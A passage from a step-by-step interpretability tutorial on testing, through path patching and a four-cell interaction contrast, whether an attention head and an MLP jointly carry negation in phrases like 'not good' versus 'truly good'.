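5. **Name a path and write down a prediction.** The claim might be that one attention head copies "not" to the position of "good", where an MLP combines the two words. The prediction is that cutting the path from this head to this MLP will reduce the contrast to less than 1 in size, while cutting paths from other heads in the same layer will leave most of it.

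6. **Cut the path and measure again.** In the two versions with "not", the MLP now receives the head's output from the matching version with "truly". If the new cells are 0.2, 2.5, 0.1 and 2.3, the contrast is 2.3 − 0.1 − 2.5 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the prediction holds. If the contrast stays near −4.4, the two words still interact, but the claim about the path is wrong or a backup has taken over. The researcher can test for a backup by holding the other heads at their original outputs.

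7. **Run the intervention in reverse.** The researcher inserts the head's output from "not good" into the run on "truly good", again only where the MLP receives it. If this path is enough to carry the negation, the logit difference should fall from 2.5 towards −2.0.

8. **Find where the words combine.** The researcher computes the four-cell contrast for each unit in the MLP, before and after its nonlinear function. Units whose contrast is near zero before the function and large after it are the candidates. Holding those units at their "truly good" values during the run on "not good" should then restore most of the positive verdict.
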